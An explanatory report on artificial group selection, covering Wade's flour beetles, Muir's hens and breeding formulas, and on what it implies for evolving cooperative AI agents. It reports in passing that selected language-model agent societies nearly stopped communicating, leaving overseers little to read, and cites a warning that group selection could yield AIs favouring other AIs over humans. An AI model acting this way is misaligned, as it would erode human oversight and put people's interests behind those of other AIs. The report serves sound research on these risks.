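# Lessons from artificial selection experiments for evolving cooperative AI agents

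## What is artificial group selection, and why use it on AI agents?

In artificial selection, an experimenter chooses which members of a population to breed or copy, using a score that the experimenter sets. Most breeders score individuals, for example by breeding the hens that lay the most eggs. In artificial group selection, the experimenter scores whole groups, such as a cage of hens or a colony of beetles, and breeds only from the groups that did well. Biologists have used the procedure on animals and microbes since the 1970s, and engineers have used it on teams of robots. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and deal with one another on people's behalf. Today these agents are mostly built on large language models.

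To apply group selection to AI agents, a researcher runs many groups on the same task, scores each group's joint result, copies the members of the best groups with small changes, discards the rest, and repeats the process. An early paper on a related method, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018), combined reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) with selection at more than one level, and obtained agents with a learned bias towards cooperation. Others have suggested the idea more informally. In the discussion under Elmore's *Genes did misalignment first* (2025), an essay that compares the training of neural networks with natural selection, one participant proposed keeping swarms of agents in separate sandboxes, letting them compete on safety and performance, and amplifying the better swarm. The participant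 hoped that agents would then hold one another to good norms, for instance against deception. A forum writer called ozb likewise suggested having models learn morals under evolutionary pressures designed to push them towards cooperation.

Artificial group selection is attractive because cooperation is hard to write down, while a group's results are often easy to measure. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, using simulated societies of six language-model agents on a small grid. The agents gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects, and every ten turns the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least. All six follow one "constitution", a short list of rules in plain English. A society's score is 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, with a minimum of zero. A constitution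 telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote knowing the objective scored 0.332. Thirty rounds of scoring societies and rewriting the better constitutions produced one that scored 0.556, with concrete rules such as depositing resources at once. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative norms can be "discovered rather than prescribed".

That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the whole gain in the score came from productivity, which rose from 30% to 91%. Societies under the helpful, harmless and honest rules already had no conflict and just as many survivors. The agents had become better organised but no more peaceable. They had also almost stopped talking, though nobody had asked them to. Messages and other social actions fell from 62.2% of their actions to 0.9%. This did no harm on the grid, but a supervisor who relies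 on reading agents' messages would have had little to read. A score of this kind is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the experimenter wants and determines who gets copied.

Safety is another reason to score groups. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze propose rewarding groups of autonomous agents because individually greedy strategies can lower everyone's performance, as in stop-and-go traffic. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, expect agents to represent the interests of different people and companies, which gives them reasons to defect on one another. However, the textbook AI Safety Book warns that group selection could yield AI systems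 that favour other AIs over humans.

### What selection needs

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that a population must meet for selection to change it. Its members must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. Genes, organisms and groups can all meet these conditions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* explains.

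Flour beetles vary in their genes and pass those genes to the next generation through their eggs. The experimenter selects among colonies by founding new ones from some and discarding the others. A robot's controller is often a small neural network, a list of numbers that turn sensor readings into motor commands. A computer program creates variation by changing a few of these numbers at random. Copying the list provides heredity, and the program selects by copying high-scoring lists more often.

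With a language-model agent, the inherited material can be the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every task). In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used twenty agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts. When an agent went bankrupt in the simulated market, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation" and a new agent received the rewritten prompt. They also ran a neutral control, in which prompts were still copied with variation but chance alone decided which agents left and which became parents. This control matters because a language model's rewriting may shift prompts steadily in one direction even without selection.

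Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that passes to the next generation. For groups, it is how closely offspring groups resemble their parent groups. It is imperfect for agents even though a computer can copy a prompt exactly, because the experimenter selects on a score that depends partly on luck. A language model with the same prompt does not act the same way twice. Kumar and colleagues scored each constitution on only two runs during the search, and the best reached 0.577. Over ten runs, it averaged 0.556. A small drop like this is expected when someone picks the highest of many noisy scores.

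### Winning inside the group and winning as a group

The level at which the experimenter selects matters most in a social dilemma, where each individual gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example, the public goods game. Each player has one unit and either contributes it to a common pot (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). The pot doubles and all players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. In a group of four, each unit contributed therefore returns half a unit to every player, including the contributor.

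| Cooperators among the four | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 4 |

In every mixed group the defectors are one unit ahead. Yet each extra cooperator adds one unit to the group's total.

Suppose there are two such groups, one with three cooperators and the other with one, so half of the eight players cooperate. Under individual selection, the experimenter chooses parents by their own scores, regardless of how they affect the rest of their group. If players leave copies in proportion to what they earned, the cooperators, who earned 5 of the 12 units, fall from 50% of players to about 42% in the next generation. Under group selection, with the same players and payoffs, the experimenter discards the group that scored 5 and copies the group that scored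 7, so cooperators rise to 75%.

The rise depends on the groups being different. Had each contained two cooperators and two defectors, both would have scored 6, and selection could not have favored either. How much groups differ depends on relatedness (r), which measures how alike group members are in what they inherit, from 0 for random strangers to 1 for identical copies. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a costly helpful trait spreads when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the others. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, caution that theory of this kind deals with reproductive success and does not fully explain how a trait such as body weight responds to breeding when animals affect one another. The rule applies to the game above because earnings decide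 how many copies a player leaves. A cooperator loses a net half unit and the other three players gain one and a half between them, so cooperation spreads if r is above one third. Full siblings (r = 0.5) would exceed that threshold, but half-siblings (r = 0.25) would not. In a group of 64 under the same doubling rule, the threshold rises to about 0.49.

AI agents have an advantage over livestock here because whoever runs them can give every member of a group the same prompt or weights, as Kumar and colleagues did with their constitutions. This makes r equal to 1. No member can then get ahead of its group mates by inheriting a greedier rule, because they all inherit the same one.

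When different models share a group, individual and group interests conflict again. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had commercial language models play a game in groups of six. Players pay into a pool over ten rounds and may lose all their savings if the pool misses its target. The researchers proved that, unless the loss is certain, a player who pays less than another group member can expect to earn more than that member, whether or not the group meets its target. They then used the payoffs they had measured to simulate agents copying better-paid agents. When the population was a single group, the model that contributed least won. At a 90% risk of loss, the resulting groups met the target in 47% of games, against 76% for groups of models picked at random. But when the population was thirty agents mixed at random across groups, the winner at moderate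 and high risk was a model that paid exactly its fair share. Whether copying the best earners harms the group therefore depends largely on whether an agent's rivals are also members of its group.

### The dispute over group selection in nature

The same arithmetic underlies a long dispute in biology. Vero Wynne-Edwards and others argued that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food, because groups that did so outlasted groups that did not. John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George C. Williams in 1966 criticized this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, they considered group selection an inherently weak force, and mathematical models seemed to show that it had significant effects only under a narrow range of conditions. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, describes a simulation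 in which altruism reduced fitness by 3%, purely altruistic groups were twice as fit as purely selfish ones, and groups had 25 members. Altruists and egoists coexisted under these conditions, but the altruists vanished when groups had 50 members or altruism reduced fitness by 6%.

David Sloan Wilson and others revived the theory of group selection in the 1970s in a more careful form, which treats selection within groups and selection between groups as opposing forces of varying strength. Scientific American gives the example of bacteria that float on a polymer mat that only some of them produce. All of them benefit from the mat, but if the non-producers multiply too much, it sinks and they all die. Biologists still disagree about how often selection between groups is the stronger force in the wild.

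The laboratory procedure does not depend on whether group selection is common in nature. Muir and colleagues write that group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, migrants are rare, and a failed group leaves no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think this combination is unusual in nature, but an experimenter can impose it, as Michael Wade did with flour beetles in the 1970s. Someone who agrees with Williams about wild animals, or doubts the forecast that competition will make AI systems selfish, can still expect a breeder who selects animals by their cage's overall score to change the animals' traits.

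### How far selection moves a trait, and what moves with it

Breeders predict the result of a round of selection with the breeder's equation, which Iowa State University's *Selection Response* traces to the geneticist Jay Lush:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. R, the response, is the average of their offspring minus the same population average. R equals h² times S, where h² is the narrow-sense heritability, the share of the trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes. If the parents average 10 units above the population and h² is 0.5, their offspring will average 5 units above it.

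Breeders often express S in standard deviations and call the result the selection intensity, i. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington (2020), i is 0.80 when the breeder keeps the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth and 2.67 for the top hundredth, so cutting the share kept from a fifth to a hundredth less than doubles the intensity. The equation is safe to use for one generation, but Walsh (2016) notes that using it for several requires a reliable estimate of h² and an environment and genetic make-up that stay the same. These conditions are hard to meet when the agents' environment consists largely of other evolving agents.

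Selection on one trait can also move another that nobody scored. A correlated trait changes because it is inherited together with the one under selection. Walsh (2021), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the size of the change in an unscored trait Y when the breeder selects on a trait X:

CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_PY

CR_Y is the correlated response, the change in the average of Y after one generation, and i is the intensity of selection on X. h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r_G, measures the correlation between the inherited influences on X and Y, and runs from −1 to 1. σ_PY is the standard deviation of the measured values of Y in the population.

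Suppose a breeder keeps roughly the best 38% of animals, which makes i equal to 1. Let h be 0.6 for both traits, r_G −0.5 and σ_PY 10. Then CR_Y = 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × (−0.5) × 10 = −1.8, so trait Y falls by 1.8 units a generation even though no one is selecting on it. If nothing else changed, after ten generations it would have fallen by 18 units, or nearly two standard deviations. If X also has a standard deviation of 10, it rises by 3.6 units a generation, so a breeder who records only X would see steady improvement and miss the decline in Y.

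Inspecting the chosen parents does not reliably reveal how selecting on one trait will change another. Walsh gives a case in which parents selected on X are also 5 units above average in Y, and Y has a heritability of 0.3. The response in Y could be positive, negative or zero, so multiplying the two numbers to predict a gain of 1.5 would be a mistake. The response depends on the genetic correlation, r_G, which the parents' own measurements do not show. Genetic correlations arise mainly when one gene affects two traits, and a sentence in a prompt can also affect two traits. Pilgrim and colleagues found that agents that wrote more text in working out a sum were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents. This is a correlation in behaviour, not r_G itself, but much of it probably comes from the prompts, since the agents inherited nothing else.

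Selecting cooperative agents by a proxy, such as their group's total score, may produce unintended strategies, meaning ways of scoring well that the experimenter did not want or foresee. A group's total can rise because its members help one another, but also for other reasons. The obvious alternative is direct training, which changes a model with examples, feedback or rewards that target the wanted behaviour itself. It is not obvious in advance whether direct training does better, because it requires somebody to recognise good cooperation and describe it well enough to reward it, and scoring groups was meant to avoid that work.

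## What happened when flour beetles were selected for population size?

In 1976 and 1977, the biologist Michael Wade published experiments in which he selected some lines of flour beetle colonies for having many adults and others for having few. Both responded within a few generations. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists the 1977 paper as the first experimental study of group selection. The lines selected for small colonies were later cited as a warning, because their beetles ate more of one another's young.

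### How Wade selected colonies

The red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, is about 4 mm long and lives in the flour it eats. In a warm laboratory it develops from egg to adult in about 30 days, with roughly 3 days as an egg, 20 as a larva and 4 as a pupa (Pointer, Gage and Spurgin, 2021, *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*). All these stages share the same flour, so adults and larvae keep coming across eggs and pupae, and often eat them.

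Wade started each colony with a small group of adults, waited 37 days (a little longer than one generation), and counted the adults. He founded the next set of colonies from those with the most adults in the lines selected for large size, and from those with the fewest in the lines selected for small size. He discarded the rest and repeated the cycle. Selection depended only on the adult count, regardless of how many eggs, larvae and pupae a colony had or how it had reached that count.

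Wade put the original groups together at random, as *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes, so the colonies did not begin as families. After that, the founders of each new colony all came from one parent colony, an arrangement Goodnight calls a propagule pool. The alternative is a migrant pool, in which the experimenter mixes the members of all the chosen groups before dividing them into new ones. Mixing removes most of the differences between groups in every round. Without it, colonies can drift further apart over many generations, which gives group selection more differences to act on. Early mathematical models of group selection assumed a migrant pool, and Goodnight gives this as one reason they predicted weaker responses than experimenters found.

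Wade also kept control lines without group selection. Some beetles in each control colony still left more offspring than others, so Wade used these lines to measure how natural selection within colonies affected their size.

### Large colonies, small colonies and shrinking controls

The selected lines diverged from the controls within three or four generations, and at times differed from them by more than 200%. After nine rounds, colonies averaged 178 adults in the lines selected for large size and 20 in the lines selected for small size, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The control colonies shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 over the same period.

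The decline in the controls changes how the other two results should be interpreted. If all the lines began at about the same size, colonies selected for large size were slightly smaller after nine rounds than at the start, but selection had prevented most of a steep decline. The small lines lost about 180 adults per colony, but the controls lost about 150 without any selection for size. Without controls, an experimenter would have concluded that selection for large size had failed and that selection for small size had worked far better than it did.

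Later studies have not always had such controls. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, a study of cereal crops, compared group-selected plants with conventional varieties and with the first generation of the experiment. It acknowledges that a firm conclusion would need control groups from the same starting material, with a group chosen at random to continue each round.

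Wade attributed the decline in the controls to strong natural selection within colonies. Such selection could have favored cannibalism. A beetle that eats an egg gains nutrition, which Pointer and colleagues report can make up for the harm from crowding, but the colony loses a future adult. This is a social dilemma, and in the control lines nothing offset the individual's advantage.

Natural selection may also have slowed the beetles' development. Dawson (1977), in *Evolutionary adjustment of developmental time in mixed populations of flour beetles*, found that in dense colonies of beetles of similar age, large larvae ate many of the first individuals to pupate. Fast developers were therefore at risk, and a colony of slow developers has fewer adults on day 37. Inbreeding, which is more likely with small founding groups, may also have reduced numbers, as it can do so without any selection.

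### What changed in the beetles

In a follow-up published in 1979, Wade tested beetles from the large and small lines for traits that might explain their population sizes. He found changes in fecundity (the number of eggs females lay), development time, body weight and the rate of cannibalism.

Each of these can alter the number of adults on day 37. Females that lay fewer eggs leave fewer adults. Slower development can lower the count even if no beetles die, because beetles that are still pupae on day 37 aren't counted. Body weight is harder to interpret because it can be a result of a colony's numbers as well as a cause of them. Pointer and colleagues report that beetles raised in crowded flour are lighter and later reproduce less well.

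Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism fell in the lines selected for large colonies and rose in the lines selected for small ones. Its effect on population size depends on which beetles are eating and which life stage they eat. In a separate laboratory study by Flinn (2012), larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females seven and adult males two. But according to Pointer and colleagues, adults eating pupae is the most effective check on adult numbers. A pupa has already survived the egg and larval stages and would soon have become an adult.

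Wade attributed part of the difference in colony size to the four changes, but how much each one contributed is unknown. Goodnight notes that Wade did not examine the genetic basis of the difference, and thinks that inherited ways in which beetles affect one another probably contributed. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes that group selection changed population size in both directions while individual selection was not effective, which would fit Goodnight's explanation.

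A later experiment suggests that the contributions may be impossible to separate. In 1990, Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for the population size or emigration rate of one species. Both traits responded in both species. When Goodnight measured each species alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared. Pairing each selected species with an unselected strain of the other restored the differences in emigration but not those in population size. Selection had changed population size by changing how two particular populations affected each other. Something similar could happen within one species, since a colony's losses to cannibalism depend on how many young the beetles produce as well as on how readily they eat them.

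### Yudkowsky's argument from the small colonies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on Read the Sequences uses the beetle lines selected for small population size to illustrate a reasoning error. Somebody who built a toy ecosystem and watched the foxes eat all the rabbits would want the foxes to breed less. Yudkowsky argues that Wynne-Edwards and others found such restraint beautiful and then looked for reasons why evolution would produce it.

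On this account, Wade's result exposed the mistake, because beetles selected for small populations ate eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding. Yudkowsky says that they ate female larvae especially, but Goldsby and colleagues, who also describe the rise in cannibalism, mention no such preference. Yudkowsky calls the outcome "massively obvious in retrospect" because, he argues, anyone calmly listing ways to keep a population small would have thought of eating the young long before voluntary restraint. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the beetles again to warn against expecting a non-human process to reach the solutions people would choose.

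Much of this is right. Biologists did expect restraint in nature, and even Goodnight, who defends group selection as an experimental method, counts the attempt to explain self-regulating populations in this way among its "dismal failures". The small lines did become more cannibalistic, and there was good reason to expect this, which strengthens Yudkowsky's case. A female that lays fewer eggs leaves fewer offspring than her neighbours, so natural selection within the colony works against her. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs is better fed and has fewer competitors. Natural selection within colonies and Wade's selection between them could therefore both favor cannibalism in the small lines, while restraint in laying had to spread despite selection within colonies.

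The account is less accurate about how the beetles changed. It says that they ate their young and did not reduce their breeding, which goes beyond the evidence. Cannibalism was only one of the changes. Fecundity changed too, and if this helped produce the gap between the lines, females in the small lines presumably laid fewer eggs than females in the large ones. It is hard to distinguish that from restraint by counting adults, though it need not have been restraint in Wynne-Edwards's sense, since a female in poor health also lays fewer eggs.

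The beetles were already cannibals before Wade began, so selection raised the rate of a common behaviour, which is a smaller change than creating a new one. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* (2014) notes that biologists had known of egg cannibalism in these beetles for over 80 years, since decades before Wade's work. Pointer and colleagues describe it as central to how flour beetle populations regulate themselves. Egg-laying also regulates these populations, because females lay fewer eggs as chemical secretions build up in crowded flour. Selection could therefore have drawn on either habit.

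Yudkowsky also leaves out the controls and the large lines. Most of the fall from 200 adults to 20 also occurred in the controls, so readers who hear only about the small lines will attribute too much of it to the experimenter's selection. In the large lines, the same procedure made beetles less cannibalistic, despite any advantage cannibals had over their neighbours. Goldsby and colleagues treat this as a likely case of selection between groups opposing selection within them. This result is more encouraging than the small-line result for anyone hoping to get cooperation by scoring groups.

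### Did anyone want restraint?

Wade ran selection in both directions to find out whether differences between colonies could respond to it, and how strongly. A related paper, *Group Selection, Population Growth Rate, and Competitive Ability in the Flour Beetles* (Wade, 1980), describes beetle populations selected for increased and decreased productivity, which could be achieved in any way. Goodnight distinguishes between two approaches to group selection, and the distinction applies here. Some biologists study group selection to explain why animals have their traits, and this leads them to altruism. Experimenters apply it as a treatment and measure the response, often in traits with no obvious connection to altruism. For example, Goodnight once selected groups of cress plants by leaf area, partly because it was easy to measure.

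Wade's procedure also lacked the mechanism that was supposed to favor restraint, the starvation of groups that bred too fast. In the lines selected for small populations, Wade removed the larger colonies himself, whether or not they were short of flour. Two colonies with the same count were equally eligible to be parents, even if one ate most of its young and the other laid few eggs.

Wade measured only the number of beetles, but the experiment has been taught at university as selection for restraint. In the lecture notes *Levels of Selection*, Sinervo (1997) describes it as "in the spirit of Wynne-Edwards" and says it altered the beetles' "self-limiting capabilities".

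Cannibalism would count as an unintended strategy, as this report uses the term, if the experimenter had wanted restraint. The term fits Wade's experiment less well, because he selected for fewer adults and got them. He may not have foreseen the cannibalism, but it did not defeat the experiment's purpose.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, J Thomas objected that people short of resources have often thought of ugly solutions, such as enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that his claim was about what had occurred to the group selectionists, and that cannibalism had not occurred to them. His reply defends the essay as a history of Wynne-Edwards and his allies, but it does not show that Wade, or anyone else who worked with flour beetles, expected the beetles to restrain their breeding.

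A reader called bigjeff5 argued that selecting for few larvae would have forced the beetles to restrict their breeding, whereas selecting for few adults left several ways to keep the count low. But a colony can also have few larvae because its members have eaten the eggs, as both larvae and adults did in Flinn's study. To select on laying itself, an experimenter would have to keep each female apart and collect her eggs before anything could eat them. Even then, a sterile female would get the best possible score. Each change to the score rules out some ways of getting a low count, but restraint is still only one of those that remain.

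### Many ways to reach the same number

Wade scored populations only on their number of adults, so selection could act on any heritable difference the beetles already had that affected that number. Cannibalism was probably one such difference, since Pointer and colleagues report that flour beetle populations differ in their rates of cannibalism and that these differences persist for many tens of generations. The same reasoning may explain why the language-model societies described earlier almost stopped talking, since messages were not rewarded.

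Heritable differences of the right kind are not always present. Goodnight wrote in 2005 that every laboratory study in a list of twelve had found a significant response to group selection. *Group Selection on Population Size Affects Life-History Patterns in the Entomopathogenic Nematode* (Bashey and Lively, 2009) reports mixed results from a later experiment modelled on Wade's, using tiny worms that infect and kill caterpillars. Bashey and Lively put about 15 worms into each caterpillar and counted the young that came out, adjusting for the caterpillar's weight. In each line, they used the worms from the caterpillar with the most young (high lines) or the fewest (low lines) to infect the next 20 caterpillars. They ran the experiment three times, with five high and five low lines each time. After four rounds of selection, only one of the three runs had produced a significant difference.

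In that experiment, worms in the low lines also became larger and left their hosts later. By the third round, only half of the low-line caterpillars had released any young by day 12, whereas three quarters had normally done so by day 11. Bashey and Lively stopped counting four weeks after infection, so worms that emerged after that did not add to the score. Some lines may therefore have scored low because their worms emerged late, much as Wade's beetles could have scored low because they developed slowly. The successful experiment also lacked the randomly selected control lines used in the two that showed no response, so it is unclear whether the high lines rose or the low lines fell.

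Group selection can make animals treat one another better or worse, depending on whether harmful behaviour raises or lowers the group's score. Eating pupae reduces the number of adults, so it hurt a colony's chance of being selected when Wade selected for large populations and helped when he selected for small ones. The beetles, the flour and the 37-day cycle were the same in both cases. An experimenter who scores teams of agents can consider in advance whether an increase in each harmful behaviour the agents already show would raise or lower the team's score.

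## Why can breeding from the best individuals make the group worse?

A hen may lay many eggs partly because she keeps her cage mates away from the food. If a breeder breeds from her because she lays well, her daughters can inherit both the laying and the bullying, and they will share cages with birds like themselves. The next generation may then lay fewer eggs than the last. Geneticists can predict when this will happen, and William Muir of Purdue University tested the theory on laying hens and Japanese quail.

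### Muir's hens

Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and egg producers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried to breed hens that could live together with untrimmed beaks. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he put each sire family (half-sisters with the same father) in its own cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on how well its members survived and laid. He also bred an unselected control line of about the same size, with one hen per cage.

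| Selected line, yearly figures | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The hens produced more eggs mainly because they lived longer. Eggs per hen housed, which includes hens that died, rose by 160%. Days survived doubled, while the daily laying rate rose by only about a third. Egg weight did not change. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, and the laying rate kept rising by 4% a generation.

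In generation 6, 9.1% of the control hens died, although they had no cage mates to peck them. The selected hens therefore survived as well in group cages as unselected hens did alone, and Muir concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks would not reduce deaths further. But because the controls lived in single cages, we can't use them to tell how much of the fall in mortality from 68% came from breeding and how much from changes in housing or care over the years.

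*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared hens from the selected line, the control line and a commercial strain, all with intact beaks and housed in cages of twelve. The selected hens had fewer hostile encounters than the controls they descended from, and the commercial hens had the most. Muir also told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, that in a trial of hens with intact beaks, 40% of the commercial hens died within about 30 weeks, compared with 4% of his own.

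### Did Muir also breed a line of violent hens?

Popular accounts describe a second line. In his introduction to an interview with Muir, ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage. He says that within several generations the hens had become so aggressive that six of the nine in one cage were dead and the other three had plucked each other bare. ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual* repeats the story, and the lecture slides *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits* say the 1996 paper included a line selected on individual egg number.

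Management writers have also used the story. Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order* describes only two cages, one filled with the best egg layers. It traces the story's fame to a 2015 TED talk by Margaret Heffernan, who compared companies that favor star employees to a cage of "superchickens". Muir told the magazine that the super birds were really the ones that got along, and that he could speak only about genetics.

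Muir's summary of the 1996 experiment describes the group-selected line and the unselected control but mentions no line bred from the best hens. The third stock in Craig and Muir's comparison was a commercial strain, and the 1994 newspaper report also compares Muir's hens with commercial ones. To breed from the best layer in each cage, Muir would first have needed a way to tell which hen had laid which egg. He explains in the ProSocial World interview that nobody could do this in shared cages, which is why egg companies had moved their breeding hens into single cages.

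However, Muir has said something close to the popular story. In 2013, Muir and colleagues wrote that Muir and Craig had compared individual and group selection starting from the same base population, and that individual selection had made survival worse. In the interview, Muir did not correct Wilson's account, but he mentioned using a poultry company's birds to demonstrate the results.

The violent hens were therefore probably commercial birds whose ancestors had been chosen for their own laying. That would make them weaker evidence than the story suggests, because they differed from Muir's hens in ancestry as well as in how breeders had selected them. If their ancestors were tested alone in cages, bullying could not have improved their scores, so any rise in aggression would have had to come from genes that also affected laying, or from chance. The 160% increase in eggs matches Muir's figures,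 but none of these accounts gives a number for the supposed decline.

### Direct and social effects

The theory doesn't depend on the story. In 1967 a geneticist named Griffing divided an animal's score into a direct effect, which its own genes and circumstances have on its score, and social effects, which come from its group mates. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* sets out the model for a group of n animals:

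P_i = D_i + the sum of S_j over the other n − 1 animals

P_i is the score of animal i, D_i is its direct effect, and S_j is the social effect of group mate j on i. Each effect has an inherited part, written A_D or A_S, and a part that comes from the environment. An animal's direct effect appears once, in its own score. Its social effect appears n − 1 times, in the scores of its mates. What it contributes to the average of the next generation is therefore its total breeding value:

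TBV_i = A_D,i + (n − 1)A_S,i

The textbook chapter *Associative Effects* gives an example with four unrelated animals in a group, a population average of 20 and no environmental effects.

| Animal | Direct effect | Social effect on each mate | Own score | Total breeding value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | 33 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 26 | 2 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | −8 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Animal 1 has the best score and the worst total breeding value. It gains 9 from its own direct effect and 4 from its group mates, but it takes 4 from each of the other three. Part of its lead comes from lowering the others' scores but not its own. If a breeder mates the two top scorers, their offspring will average 19.5, below the population average. The two lowest scorers would give 20.5. The best pair is animals 2 and 4, which have the highest total breeding values and would give 21.5.

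Plants can show the same pattern. The chapter describes a 1963 barley study in which the varieties that yielded most in mixed plots yielded less in single-variety plots, where the highest yields came from varieties that had done badly in the mixed plots.

An animal's own score can hide much of what it passes on. For survival time in one population of hens, an analysis that ignored social effects put the heritability at 0.07. When the researchers included social effects, the ratio of heritable variation to total variation in the hens' scores rose to 0.20, so the first analysis had missed about two thirds of the heritable variation. This ratio can exceed 1, because an animal affects several groupmates and each of those effects counts towards its total breeding value. Muir and colleagues use this to explain why, in the first generations of the hen experiment, the offspring improved by more than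 the advantage of the parents Muir had selected. That result surprised Muir, and the ordinary breeder's equation does not allow it.

### When does individual selection backfire?

The response to selection equals the selection intensity multiplied by the standard deviation of total breeding values and by the accuracy. Accuracy here means the correlation between the score that the breeder selects on and the total breeding value. If it is negative, selecting for higher scores lowers the population's average. For individual selection, the accuracy is:

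{r · σ²_TBV + (1 − r)[σ²_D + (n − 1)σ_DS]} / (σ_TBV · σ_P)

In this formula r is relatedness, σ²_D is the variance of inherited direct effects, and σ_DS is their covariance with inherited social effects, which is negative when animals that do well tend to harm their mates. σ_P is the standard deviation of individual scores. With σ²_S for the variance of inherited social effects, the variance of total breeding values is:

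σ²_TBV = σ²_D + 2(n − 1)σ_DS + (n − 1)²σ²_S

The denominator of the accuracy formula is always positive, so the numerator determines the direction of the response. When group mates are unrelated, r is 0 and only the part in square brackets remains. Individual selection then makes the group worse if the harm to mates that goes with a good score, counted once for each mate, is greater than the inherited variation in direct effects.

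For example, hens kept nine to a cage might have a direct variance of 1, a social variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.15. If the hens are unrelated, the numerator of the formula is 1 + 8(−0.15) = −0.2. Because this is negative, breeding from the best layers will reduce the number of eggs, even though the harm to any one cage mate is small.

Group size matters for the same reason. With these numbers, individual selection would work in cages of seven, where the formula's numerator is 0.1, but would fail in cages of eight, where it is −0.05. This assumes that the harm a hen does to each mate doesn't shrink as the number of mates grows. It does shrink if she eats a fixed amount of extra food, because more mates share the loss. Muir says in the interview that some pig breeders dismissed social effects as small because they overlooked how many pen mates each pig affects.

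If the cage mates are full sisters, r is 0.5. The variance of total breeding values is 1 − 2.4 + 2.56 = 1.16, and the top of the formula becomes 0.5(1.16) + 0.5(−0.2) = 0.48. The same method now increases the number of eggs, because a hen that inherits a tendency to bully lives with sisters who often share it, which lowers her own score. The method increases egg numbers when relatedness is above about 0.15, so it would also work with half-sisters, whose relatedness is 0.25.

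Group selection cannot go backwards in this model. Its accuracy is:

[1 + (n − 1)r] · σ_TBV / (n · σ_group)

Here σ_group is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. No term in this formula can be negative, but the accuracy is low when group mates are unrelated, because the groups' averages then differ little.

Taking the best hen from each cage, as in the popular story, differs from both methods. Individual selection in the formula ranks all the hens together, while this method compares each hen only with her cage mates. It rewards harm directly, because a hen can come first by harming the others. The table gives the covariance between each kind of score and the total breeding value for the nine-hen example. A negative covariance means that selection makes the group worse.

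| Relatedness | Best hens overall | Best hen compared with her cage mates | Best cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |

A hen's score is her cage's average plus her own difference from that average, so the first number in each row is the sum of the other two. The numbers show only the direction of the response, because its speed also depends on how much the scores vary and how strictly the breeder selects.

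Wilson argues in another ProSocial World essay that kinship cannot explain why the results differed, because the hens lived with siblings under both methods. The table supports his reasoning, whether or not Muir ever ran the first method. Housing hens with relatives makes it safe to choose the best hens overall, but only reduces the damage from choosing the best hen in each cage.

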